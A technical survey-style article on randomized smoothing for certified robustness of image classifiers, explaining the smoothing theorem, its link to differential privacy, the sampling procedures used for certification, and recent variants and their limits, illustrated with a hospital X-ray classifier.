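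With two classes, σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, R is about 0.641. If the base classifier is a half-space and the attacker moves the input 0.65 straight towards its boundary, the leading class falls to 49.3% of the votes and loses, so a claimed radius of 0.65 would be false for that classifier. The proof also shows why the changes the theorem covers form a ball in the ℓ2 norm, since a change in any direction can be the worst one for some classifier.

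For a particular network, the true safe distance can be much larger than R. Cohen and colleagues give an extreme example with a single input value. Suppose the base classifier outputs "healthy" for values between −0.52 and 0.52 and "pneumonia" for all others, and σ is 1. At the value 0, "pneumonia" gets about 60% of the votes, so the certified radius is only about 0.25. But moving the input away from 0 in either direction makes the noisy values less likely to fall in the "healthy" interval, which increases the vote for "pneumonia". The smoothed classifier therefore outputs "pneumonia" for every input, although the theorem guarantees this only within the certified radius. Proving a larger radius would require more information about the base classifier than its votes at one input.

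For a two-class linear classifier, by contrast, smoothing doesn't change the predictions, and the certified radius R equals the distance from the input to the decision boundary.

### One curve for both attackers

The formula in the proof is the Gaussian trade-off curve that limits membership tests in private training:

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ).

In smoothing, the base classifier f serves as the test. Suppose f answers "healthy" for a share pB of the noisy copies of an X-ray with pneumonia. After a change of length r to the X-ray, f answers "healthy" for a share of at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ) of the new noisy copies. This is the same formula with μ = r/σ.

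| | Private training | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| What the noise hides | One record's clipped gradient | The attacker's change to the image |
| μ | 1/σ for one step on the full dataset | r/σ |
| The test | The attacker's rule for answering "member" | The base classifier |
| False positive rate | Share of non-members labelled "member" | Share of votes for the wrong class before the change |
| Highest true positive rate | Share of members labelled "member" | Largest possible share of votes for the wrong class after the change |

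With σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.5 gives μ = 1. If "healthy" has 10% of the votes before the change, it can have at most 39% afterwards. This is the same limit as for the earlier attacker who had to pick one record out of ten.

The privacy attacker chooses the test but can't influence the record or the noise. The attacker on inputs chooses the change to the input, but the test is a network that the hospital has already trained. The smoothing theorem requires no assumption about the network because the curve covers every possible test.

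Lyu and colleagues prove the connection in general. If each noisy prediction satisfies a trade-off curve T, which gives the highest true positive rate at each false positive rate, then after any allowed change the leading class keeps at least 1 − T(1 − pA) of the votes and any other class gets at most T(pB). The prediction is safe as long as the first bound is greater than the second. Using the Gaussian curve for T gives Cohen and colleagues' radius. A developer who uses another kind of noise can use the curve for that noise instead.

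### How much the first bound lost

The table compares the two radii for two classes and σ = 0.5. The PixelDP column uses the best allowed ε and δ for each case.

| Share of votes for the leading class | Exact radius | Radius from PixelDP's condition |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.127 | 0.030 |
| 90% | 0.641 | 0.195 |
| 99% | 1.163 | 0.277 |
| 99.9% | 1.545 | 0.284 |

When pA is 90%, PixelDP's radius is largest at ε ≈ 0.94 and δ ≈ 0.07, and the exact radius is still more than three times as large. As pA approaches 1, the exact radius grows without limit, but PixelDP's never exceeds 0.57σ, or 0.285 at σ = 0.5, because its noise formula holds only for ε up to 1.

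Most of the loss comes from that noise formula, which gives a valid δ for Gaussian noise but not the smallest one. At ε = 0, the smallest δ is 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1, and PixelDP's condition reduces to pA − pB > 2δ. With vote shares of 90% and 10%, δ can be just under 0.4, which gives a radius of about 0.52. The rest of the gap to 0.641 arises because the condition applies one pair of ε and δ to both classes, whereas the trade-off curve contains the best pair for each. After PixelDP and before the exact result, Li and colleagues used a different measure of how far apart two distributions are and obtained a larger radius than PixelDP's, but still not the largest possible.

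Cohen and colleagues replaced the name PixelDP with "randomized smoothing" because their proof no longer used differential privacy. Trade-off curves show that the connection to differential privacy was sound from the start, but (ε, δ) pairs described the noise poorly, as they do in private training.

### From the theorem to a certificate

The hospital can't compute pA exactly for a neural network, because that would require the network's answer on every possible noisy copy. It has to estimate pA by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use the following procedure to certify one image:

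1. The program makes 100 noisy copies of the image, runs the base classifier on each, and picks the class with the most votes.
2. It makes 100,000 new noisy copies and counts the votes for that class.
3. From this count, it computes a lower bound on pA that is correct with a probability of at least 99.9%.
4. If the lower bound is above 50%, the program returns the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise it abstains.

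The program picks the class from one sample of noisy copies and estimates its probability from a separate, larger sample. If it used the same copies for both, it would tend to pick a class that happened to come up often in that sample and then overestimate its probability. A wrong pick usually does no harm, because a class that isn't the most probable will rarely have a lower bound above 50% in the larger sample.

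Suppose the classifier labels 90,000 of the 100,000 noisy copies of an X-ray "pneumonia", with σ = 0.5. The lower bound on pA is about 89.7%, which gives a certified radius of 0.632, compared with 0.641 if pA were known to be exactly 90%. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the lower bound would be about 87% and the radius only about 0.55.

The program bounds pB by 1 − pA, the value it would have if all the remaining votes went to a single rival, rather than estimating it separately. This bound is conservative when there are many classes. If the leading class has 45% of the votes and no other class has more than 5%, the theorem gives a radius of about 0.38 at σ = 0.5, but the program abstains. Cohen and colleagues found that in practice most of the remaining votes usually go to one runner-up, so they accepted the looser bound for a simpler procedure.

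Sampling limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. If all n copies get the same class, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on pA is only 0.001^(1/n), so the largest radius the program can certify is σ · Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)).

| Noisy copies, all with the same class | Largest radius | At σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
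| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Using ten times as many copies raises the limit only from 3.81σ to 4.35σ. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes. A developer who wants a much larger radius has to raise σ, which makes the base classifier's task harder.

The 0.1% is the highest probability that the program returns too large a radius for a given image. If the hospital certifies 1,000 X-rays, at most one certificate will be false on average. An attacker can't raise the probability above 0.1% by choosing the image, provided that the program draws new noise after receiving it. If the attacker knew the noise in advance, they could search for an image on which that noise produced a misleading vote.

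The certificate for an uploaded image can also cover the original from before any attack. If g classifies an uploaded X-ray as "pneumonia" with a radius of 0.63, it gives every image within that distance the same class. If the scanner's original is within that distance, the attacker has not changed g's prediction.

### Predictions without a radius

When the hospital needs only the predicted class, it can use far fewer copies. In Cohen and colleagues' quicker procedure, the program counts the votes for the two leading classes and tests whether the difference could be due to chance. With 100 copies, two classes and the same 0.1% limit on errors, the program abstains unless the winner gets at least 67 votes. With σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet images when using 100 copies and on 1% when using 10,000.

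The theorem guarantees that the leading class stays ahead within the certified radius, but near the edge its share may be barely above 50%. An attacker can't make the exact smoothed classifier return the wrong class there, but may be able to make the sampled version abstain on most uploads. If the hospital passes those images to a radiologist, many abstentions could slow the clinic down.

Certifying a smaller radius, within which the leading class keeps a clear lead, solves this problem. At σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the leading class keeps at least two thirds of the votes within a distance of about 0.42. With two classes, 300 copies are then nearly always enough to confirm the lead. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a radius with such a margin but do not include it in their procedure.

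### Training on noisy images

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it gives a useful radius only if the classifier labels noisy images correctly. An ordinary network usually doesn't, because it wasn't trained on such noisy images. Lecuyer and colleagues already noted that their certified accuracy fell almost to zero when they left the noise out of training. Cohen and colleagues add new noise to each training image and keep its correct label. They found that training worked best with the same σ as at inference, and that too little noise in training did more harm than too much.

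High-resolution images tolerate more noise. Suppose the hospital doubles the width and height of its X-rays. A network could average each two-by-two block of pixels, which halves the standard deviation of the noise, and then classify the smaller image as before. The hospital can therefore double σ without losing accuracy, which also doubles the certified radius. However, changing every pixel by 0.01 now has twice the ℓ2 norm, because there are four times as many pixels, so the doubled radius gives no extra protection against this kind of change.

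### Certifying a defence in several steps

A smoothed classifier adds the same amount of noise to every part of every image. It would be useful to find the part of each image that matters and add less noise there. Several earlier defences adapted to the input in similar ways, but the standard theorem doesn't cover them. Its proof assumes that the noise level σ is the same before and after an attacker changes the image, but if σ depends on the image, the attacker's change can also affect σ.

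Composition can account for this, because the rule for combining the μ of several Gaussian steps holds even if later steps depend on the noisy results of earlier ones. Lyu and colleagues apply the rule to an image that the program examines in several noisy steps, a method they call adaptive randomized smoothing. If step i has noise σᵢ, its μ is r/σᵢ, and the certified radius for all the steps together is

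R = (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) / (2 · √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …)).

Two steps, each with σ = 0.707, together have the same certificate as a single step with σ = 0.5. Averaging two independent noisy copies with σ = 0.707 also gives one copy with σ = 0.5, so letting the second step depend on the first doesn't reduce the radius.

This composition covers only the noisy steps behind a single vote. The 100,000 copies in the certification procedure only estimate how often such a vote goes to each class, so they don't count as additional steps.

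Lyu and colleagues use two steps against attackers who may change every pixel by up to a limit t, which is an ℓ∞ limit:

1. The program adds noise to the image, and a small network turns the noisy image into a mask. The mask gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1.
2. The program multiplies the original image by the mask and adds new noise.
3. It combines the two noisy images, with more weight on the less noisy one, and passes the result to the base classifier.

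The mask weakens the attacker by removing some of the changed pixels. In an image with d pixels, a change of up to t in every pixel can have an ℓ2 norm of t√d. If the mask removes three quarters of the pixels, the remaining change has at most half that norm, so the second step needs only half as much noise for the same guarantee. With the noise budget of an ordinary smoothed classifier at σ = 0.5, the relevant pixels have noise of about 0.32 after the program combines the two images.

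An attacker with an ℓ2 limit could put the whole change into the pixels the mask keeps, so the mask would not reduce it. The advantage holds only for ℓ∞ limits, where ordinary smoothing must allow for changes to every pixel.

The method helps more when more of the image is irrelevant. Lyu and colleagues designed two tests in which most of each image was irrelevant. In the first, they pasted small CIFAR-10 pictures onto 96-by-96-pixel backgrounds. At σ = 1, their method classified 56.3% of the images correctly, compared with 33.8% for ordinary smoothing. In the second, the classifier had to decide whether the mouth in a photograph was slightly open. At σ = 0.5, the share of correct answers with a certified ℓ∞ radius of at least 0.004 rose from 45.0% to 79.3%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy rose by at most 1.6 percentage points.

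The certified changes are also small. A radius of 0.004 is about 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit in attacks on CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 tests, certifying one image took about twice as long as with ordinary smoothing.

### Noise inside a vision transformer

*Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) returns to PixelDP's idea of putting the noise inside the network. A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers with a linear layer called the patch embedding, and then uses attention to combine information from different patches. PixelDP was developed for older networks, which start with a different kind of layer.

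The position of the noise matters because PixelDP needs a limit on sensitivity, and standard attention has no such limit if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. When Yan and colleagues added noise after the first attention block, accuracy on photographs of house numbers stayed as high as without noise, at every noise level, because training had adapted the network until the noise no longer mattered. Without a sensitivity limit, the noise provided no robustness certificate. They therefore put the noise directly after the patch embedding, where they could enforce a limit after every training step.

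Gaussian noise worked there, but the Laplace version of PixelDP failed. The usual guarantee for Laplace noise requires a limit on the sum of absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm). PixelDP enforced this limit with a rule that adds up the weights of a whole patch, even though each pixel affects only a few of them. On the transformer, this rule made the weights so small that the signal was only about 4% as strong as the noise, even at the lowest noise level.

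Yan and colleagues then kept the Laplace noise and replaced the rule with a limit on how much the layer can stretch a change in the ℓ2 norm. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the network reached 92.9% without noise. L is the attack size for which they set the noise.

| Noise and limit on the patch embedding | L = 0.03 | L = 0.1 | L = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, ℓ2 limit | 84.8% | 70.2% | 43.0% |
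| Laplace, PixelDP's ℓ1 rule | 28.9% | 18.5% | 11.7% |
| Laplace, ℓ2 limit | 85.5% | 80.3% | 54.7% |

The two Laplace rows differ only in the limit, so comparing them shows that PixelDP's rule caused the failure, although each result comes from a single training run. The last row does not mean that Laplace noise is better than Gaussian noise. For the same L, the Laplace noise had a standard deviation of only 1.41L, compared with 2.54L for the Gaussian, so it disturbed the network less and gave a weaker guarantee against ℓ2 changes.

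The repair left the Laplace models without a valid certificate, since their usual guarantee requires the ℓ1 limit. Converting one limit to the other would require about 111 times as much noise, because the patch embedding has 12,288 outputs and the conversion costs the square root of that number. Yan and colleagues avoid this by adapting an existing result about Laplace noise. If the layer's output changes by at most S in the ℓ2 norm and the noise has scale b (its standard deviation is b√2), then

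ε = S²/(2b²) + (S/b) · √(2 ln(1/δ)).

The number of outputs doesn't appear in this formula. The formula holds because the outputs' random contributions to the privacy loss partly cancel, so the total depends on the ℓ2 norm of the changes rather than the sum of their absolute values. With this ε, PixelDP's condition applies to the repaired models without retraining. The CIFAR-10 model for L = 0.1 classified 64.3% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.03.

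Developers have little reason to choose Laplace noise against ℓ2 attacks. Yan and colleagues calculate that it needs a standard deviation about 1.47 times that of Gaussian noise at ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. The exact theorem also applies to Gaussian noise, and it remains valid when the noise is added after the patch embedding, if that layer can't increase the ℓ2 norm of a change. Developers can avoid the sensitivity problem by adding Gaussian noise to the image instead, because Cohen and colleagues' theorem then covers a transformer like any other base classifier.

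## What smoothing certificates cost and leave uncovered

The size of the certified radii depends heavily on how well the base classifier performs on noisy inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares smoothed networks trained on noisy images with others trained without them. The table shows their certified accuracy at σ = 0.5.

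| | Ordinary training | Training on noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any radius | 8.4% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, radius of at least 0.5 | 0.8% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet, any radius | 0.4% | 56.5% |
| ImageNet, radius of at least 0.5 | 0.2% | 45.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the smoothed ordinary network did worse than random guessing, which is right 10% of the time.

### Preparing the base classifier for noise

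Training on noisy images is the simplest remedy. In 2019 Salman and colleagues improved on this by training the smoothed classifier adversarially. For each training image, their method searches within an ℓ2 limit for an altered image that the smoothed classifier gets wrong. It estimates the gradient for this search by averaging over a few noisy copies, then trains the base classifier on noisy copies of the altered image. Another method, MACER, trains without an attack, using an objective that directly rewards a larger certified radius.

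All of these methods require the hospital to retrain its classifier. In 2020 Salman and colleagues avoided this by putting a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an existing classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier.

In 2022 a team led by Carlini used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser, so that neither part needed new training. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in an image at many different noise levels. The program uses it as follows:

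1. It adds noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. It finds the diffusion step with the same noise level and rescales the image to match.
3. The model predicts the noise, and the program subtracts all of it at once.
4. The classifier labels the cleaned image.

Diffusion models normally remove noise in many small steps, but this is slow and lets errors accumulate. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also notes that extra random steps make the votes more variable. Taking a majority vote over five denoised versions of each noisy copy reduced this variability and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet, but lowered accuracy on clean images.

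Denoising in one step leaves some noise behind. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the classifier receives x + (z − ẑ), where x is the original image, z is the added noise and ẑ is the diffusion model's estimate of that noise. The error z − ẑ grows with σ, and a classifier trained on clean images has had no training on such errors. The researchers therefore use a procedure similar to PGD to search for noise whose estimation error most harms the classifier, then train the classifier on the results. The search changes only the noise, not the original image.

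### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Researchers often compare methods by their certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Cohen and colleagues reached 49% in 2019. Carlini's team reported 71% in 2022. Much of the gain probably came from better components, since the 2022 classifier was right on 88.6% of clean images before smoothing.

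The 71% is hard to compare with later figures. Sun, Mao and Vechev got 64.4% with the same method in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), but they used σ = 0.5 or more on ImageNet, and less noise may work better for such a small radius. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski also combined a diffusion model with the same type of classifier. They got only 51.6%, with the same σ and number of noisy copies as Sun and colleagues. A difference of a few points between papers therefore means little unless the same researchers ran both methods.

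Two groups claimed in 2025 to have beaten the 2022 method in their own comparisons. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, report an average improvement of 5.3% over all radii on ImageNet, and up to 11.6% at larger ones. They train a single network to give matching internal representations to the same image at different noise levels, so it doesn't need a separate denoiser. Certification then takes about 85 times less computation on average. Hedayatnia and colleagues also claim a new record on ImageNet. An average over radii doesn't show how much accuracy has improved at a radius of 0.5, but the gain since 2022 seems much smaller than the 22 points gained between 2019 and 2022.

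### How much noise to add

With two classes, the certified radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(pA), so more noise enlarges the radius only if the leading class keeps enough of its votes. Suppose an X-ray gets 99% of the votes for "pneumonia" at σ = 0.25, 90% at σ = 0.5 and 70% at σ = 1. The radii are 0.58, 0.64 and 0.52, with the largest at σ = 0.5. For an X-ray with a fainter shadow, σ = 0.25 might be best, and σ = 0.5 might already give the wrong class.

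The table shows this trade-off in Sun and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, which used 10,000 noisy copies per image. The last column shows their method, which chooses between the two noise levels for each image.

| Certified radius of at least | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ chosen for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4% | 56.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 47.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 52.4% | 37.4% | 48.0% |
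| 1.5 | 34.8% | 29.4% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 24.0% | 17.0% |

The 0% at σ = 0.5 follows from the sampling, because even 10,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 1.60.

A careless version of the method would pick the best σ for each image and use the standard formula. This breaks the proof, which assumes a constant σ. In the earlier example with a single input value, the base classifier answers "healthy" only between −0.52 and 0.52. With σ = 1, the smoothed classifier answers "pneumonia" at 0 with a radius of about 0.25. If the program then uses σ = 0.25 at 0.1, "healthy" gets about 95% of the votes, so a change of 0.1, well inside the supposedly certified radius, reverses the prediction.

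Some earlier methods avoided this problem by storing a region around each test image and using one σ throughout the region. Their answers then depended on which images they had already processed. Sun and colleagues instead certify the choice of σ:

1. A first smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list. Its certificate gives a radius within which this choice stays the same.
2. A second smoothed classifier uses that σ to label the image and computes its own radius.
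3. The program reports the smaller of the two radii.

No change within the reported radius can alter σ, so the standard guarantee applies there. The error probabilities of the two steps add up, so each step is allowed half of the usual 0.1%. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1, about 60% longer.

The accuracy gains are modest. Sun and colleagues emphasize that on ImageNet, at a radius of 0.5, their method beat an earlier variable-noise method by 8.6% in relative terms. But the table shows that a fixed σ of 0.5 did better than both methods at that radius, even though they had fine-tuned their own classifier and not the fixed-noise one. Their method is useful to a hospital that wants one system to cover both small and large radii, but a hospital that cares about only one radius can choose a fixed σ for it.

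### The cost of sampling

Lin and colleagues needed about two minutes on a data-centre GPU to certify one ImageNet image using 100,000 noisy copies of it. At that speed, a hospital would need about 34 hours of GPU time to certify 1,000 X-rays. Methods that use diffusion models with many steps are far slower. According to Lei and colleagues, one such method, DensePure, took up to 52 minutes for one ImageNet image with only 10,000 copies.

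Better statistical methods can save much of this time without weakening the guarantee. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, a 2024 method by Voráček cut the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds by estimating the vote share more efficiently. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was about the same (45.6% compared with 45.4%).

*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that lowering this chance would take many more copies. The second point is weak, because if 90,000 of 100,000 copies vote for "pneumonia" at σ = 0.5, lowering the chance to one in a million without adding copies reduces the radius only from 0.632 to about 0.628. If the vote is unanimous, doubling the number of copies gives the same radius at the lower chance.

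*LipNeXt* is a deterministic alternative that limits how much the network can amplify a change in the input, so one run gives both a prediction and a certificate with no chance of sampling error. This restriction reduces accuracy. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues list 41.2% certified accuracy for its largest version, and they measured 56.1% for an ordinary smoothed classifier with 2,000 copies per image.

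### An approximation in place of votes

Lin and colleagues propose Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which replaces the noisy runs with a calculation:

1. The program runs the network once on the original image and computes how its internal features respond to tiny changes in the pixels.
2. It treats the network as linear around the image. Normally distributed noise in the pixels then produces approximately normally distributed class scores.
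3. It replaces this distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, which describes random lists of probabilities that add up to 1.
4. It draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, counts how often the leading class comes first, and puts a lower bound on that share into the radius formula.

The time per ImageNet image fell from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds. On a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, the time per CIFAR-10 image fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds with a compact network.

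The paper claims that this preserves the formal guarantee, but its confidence bound covers only the sampling in the last step, and the radius does not account for errors in the two earlier approximations. A separate theorem bounds the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the one it replaces, but the bound contains an unknown constant and does not cover the assumption that the network is linear. That assumption is doubtful because it holds only for small changes, and the noise at σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 norm of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image.

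The error can be large, even in the paper's own results. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reports a certified accuracy of 85.4% on CIFAR-10 for a network trained without noise, but only 8.4% when the program counts such a network's votes on real noisy copies. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues is about the real votes, so the calculated radii are unproven estimates and the method doesn't provide certificates.

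### A guarantee for the average image

Zargarbashi and colleagues also give up part of the guarantee to save computation, but they state which part. Their proxy certificate adds noise to the image once, runs the classifier, and approves the prediction if the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold.

The developer sets the threshold using a few hundred unlabelled images similar to those the system will receive. They first run the full smoothing certificate to find the images it can't certify, then choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves those images. This guarantees that, for any attack within the radius, on average at most 5% of future inputs will have a changed prediction that the proxy still approves.

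At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, the certification step took one run instead of 1,950. Choosing the class still took 50 runs on noisy copies, so the total fell from 2,000 runs to 51. Certified accuracy fell from 56.1% to 48.5%. A second version, which uses the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image, certified about as many images as ordinary smoothing but needed 829 runs on average.

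The proxy works poorly at larger radii. To keep false approvals below 5% after an attack of size r, the developer has to keep them below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ) on the calibration images. With σ = 0.5, this limit is about 2.7% at r = 0.14, 0.4% at r = 0.5 and 0.08% at r = 0.75. The 0.08% limit requires at least 1,200 calibration images, and Zargarbashi and colleagues used 500 at most. A calibration that took more computation, with up to 20,000 noisy copies of each image, reached a radius of 0.75.

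An ordinary smoothing certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false for any given image. The proxy's 5% error rate is an average over all inputs, and Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the rate can be higher for rare classes. An attacker who can choose which X-ray to alter could target a rare disease for which the proxy often fails. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the proxy for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as checking large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

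### Small changes to every pixel

An ℓ2 certificate gives little protection against an attacker who changes every pixel slightly. A change of t in each of d input values has an ℓ2 norm of t√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For a colour image with 150,528 values, an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers a change of up to 1/388 in every value, or about 0.66 of one grey level (1/255). It covers a change of one full level in at most about 65,000 of the values.

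The usual ℓ∞ limit in ImageNet attacks is 4/255, which allows an ℓ2 norm of up to about 6.1. If the leading class has 99% of the votes, certifying this radius requires noise with σ = 2.6. Pixel values range only from 0 to 1, so very little of the image would remain visible.

Researchers have proved that changing the type of noise doesn't remove this barrier. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites five such papers, published from 2020 on. Zheng and colleagues derive the minimum noise needed for a related definition of robustness, and find that Gaussian noise exceeds it by a factor of at most about √(log d) for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes. Their proof borrows from privacy research on publishing many averages at once, where the noise needed also grows with the number of values.

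The barrier applies to certificates that use only the vote shares under one kind of noise. Li and colleagues add a second vote, for example on copies whose noise vectors are unusually short. If the base classifier gets nearly all of these copies right, it can't be the worst-case classifier in the standard proof, so a larger radius is possible. They prove that, with a specially shaped noise distribution, the ℓ2 radius can reach at least 0.02σ√d for large d. At σ = 0.5, this radius would cover changes of up to about 2.5 grey levels in every value, however large the image.

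This result assumes that the base classifier makes no mistakes on a fixed share of the copies, those with the shortest noise. The certificate doesn't depend on this assumption, because the program computes the radius from the votes it counts. In experiments with 100,000 copies, the second vote consistently gave larger radii than the standard method. The radius grew with image size when Li and colleagues used 200,000 to 800,000 copies.

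### Discarding invalid copies

The hospital might also discard the many noisy copies that look nothing like an X-ray and count only the votes of the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that this can produce false certificates. If a system discards nine out of ten copies and "pneumonia" gets 90% of the remaining votes, only 9% of all copies were both kept and labelled "pneumonia". The smoothing theorem limits how fast that 9% can change, but the 90% also depends on the share of copies kept, which can change too.

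Khilji and colleagues give an example in which the input is a single number and σ = 1. The system keeps a noisy copy only if the classifier is more than 90% confident, which happens below −1 for the first class and above 1 for the second. At −0.1, the first class gets 57.6% of the votes from the kept copies, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the prediction changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. The researchers also found false radii like this in a published system that filters copies by confidence.

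The simplest fix is to count discarded copies in the total. In the example, the two classes then have 18.4% and 13.6% of all copies, and the general formula with pA and pB gives a radius of exactly 0.1. The usual formula also remains valid if the kept copies form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Images whose values all lie between 0 and 1 form such a set. But nearly every noisy copy of a real image has some value outside that range, so the hospital would discard almost all of the copies. It can instead move those values back into the range, which doesn't affect the proof because it is ordinary processing after the noise is added.

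For some non-convex filters, Khilji and colleagues prove larger radii than this simple repair gives. They make filtered smoothing sound, but do not claim to remove the dimension barrier.

### Rotations, patches and text

Cullen and colleagues' objection that norm limits miss rotations and other crude changes remains a serious one.

Smoothing can cover some of these attacks if the noise matches the change. To certify against rotation, the program can rotate the X-ray by random angles instead of adding noise to the pixels. If the angles have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and 90% of the rotated copies get the same class, the formula gives a radius of 12.8 degrees. A rotation depends on one angle instead of thousands of pixel values, so the dimension barrier doesn't arise. But software has to estimate new pixel values whenever it rotates an image, so two rotations in a row don't give exactly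 the same result as one rotation by the combined angle, and a valid proof has to allow for the difference.

For patches, the base classifier can vote on narrow vertical strips of the image. Suppose it classifies every 19-column strip of an image 224 columns wide, with strips at the edge wrapping around to the other side. A patch 50 columns wide touches at most 68 of the 224 strips, so if the leading class is more than 136 votes ahead, no patch of that width can change the result. This certificate is exact because the program checks every strip. The drawback is that the classifier never processes the whole image at once.

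The same approach works for text, where the noise can delete random tokens (words or parts of words). Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a smoothed classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. It classified 84.7% of the articles correctly with a guarantee against the insertion of any one token, and 14.5% with a guarantee against the insertion of any five.

These extensions address only part of the objection. The developer has to name the type of change in advance, and a certificate against rotation doesn't cover an attacker who also adds a sticker. Nobody has a noise distribution for "any change that keeps the meaning". A small change can also alter the meaning, as when inserting "no" before "sign of pneumonia" reverses a diagnosis, and a classifier of medical letters should then change its answer.

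Images have the same problem. Suppose a lung nodule covers 10 by 10 pixels of a greyscale X-ray and is 0.1 brighter than its surroundings. Erasing it changes the image by 1 in ℓ2 norm. If the smoothed classifier has a certified radius above 1 at this X-ray, it must give the same answer with and without the nodule.

### Stable predictions can be wrong

Since a certificate guarantees only a constant prediction, not a correct one, some certificates belong to wrong predictions. Zargarbashi and colleagues report how many ImageNet images received a certificate and how many of those also had the right class. For ordinary smoothing with a diffusion model and σ = 0.5, the results were:

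| Certified radius of at least | Images with a certificate | With a certificate and the right class | Share of certificates on wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% | 59.4% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 79.0% | 55.2% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 68.4% | 51.6% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 59.8% | 48.2% | 19% |

Predictions with larger radii were right more often, but even at a radius of 0.75, about one in five certified predictions was wrong.

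## Giving one model both guarantees

The hospital can train its classifier with DP-SGD and then smooth it at inference. The table compares the two guarantees the finished system would have.

| | Differential privacy | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| What may change | One privacy unit of the training data, in any way | The input, by less than the certified radius |
| What stays stable | The probability of any set of trained models, up to a factor of e^ε plus δ | The predicted class |
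| When the program adds noise | During training, to the sum of the clipped gradients | At inference, to the input |
| What the bound covers | Every record in every dataset | Only inputs for which the program finds a radius |
| Small probability in the guarantee | δ, the part of the change in probability that the factor e^ε doesn't cover | Sampling error, the chance that the program reports too large a radius |

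The hospital can reduce the probability of a sampling error at inference by using more noisy copies in the vote, but it cannot reduce δ after training, because δ is a property of the training procedure. A typical δ is 10⁻⁵ or less, whereas smoothing programs usually allow an error probability of 0.1%. The stricter limit for privacy makes sense because nobody can take back a leaked patient record, while a false certificate does harm only if an attacker finds a change that it wrongly rules out.

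The guarantees also limit attackers in different ways. Under differential privacy, membership inference can gradually become more accurate as ε increases. With smoothing, the predicted class doesn't change for any perturbation within the radius, but a larger perturbation may change it.

### Why neither guarantee implies the other

A training procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same network is perfectly private (ε = 0), but that network can still have adversarial examples near every image. Differential privacy limits how much one training record affects the weights, and an attacker can push an image across a nearby decision boundary without changing the weights.

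A robust classifier can still expose all of its training data. Suppose the hospital's base classifier stores every training X-ray and gives each upload the label of the closest one. Anyone who obtains this classifier also obtains the patients' X-rays, but its predictions on them can still be robust. If the stored X-rays are at least 10 apart in the ℓ2 norm, a noisy copy of one is closer to another only if the noise moves it more than 5 toward the other. With σ = 0.5, that is ten standard deviations. Nearly all the noisy copies of a stored X-ray therefore get its label, and smoothing certifies the largest radius that the number of copies allows.

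### Robust training can reveal more about its data

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, ran membership inference against models trained with six defences. Three were forms of adversarial training, and three were verifiable defences, which compute a proven upper bound on the loss within the attack limit and train the model to keep that bound low. All six made membership inference more successful than it was against ordinary models, but none of them was randomized smoothing.

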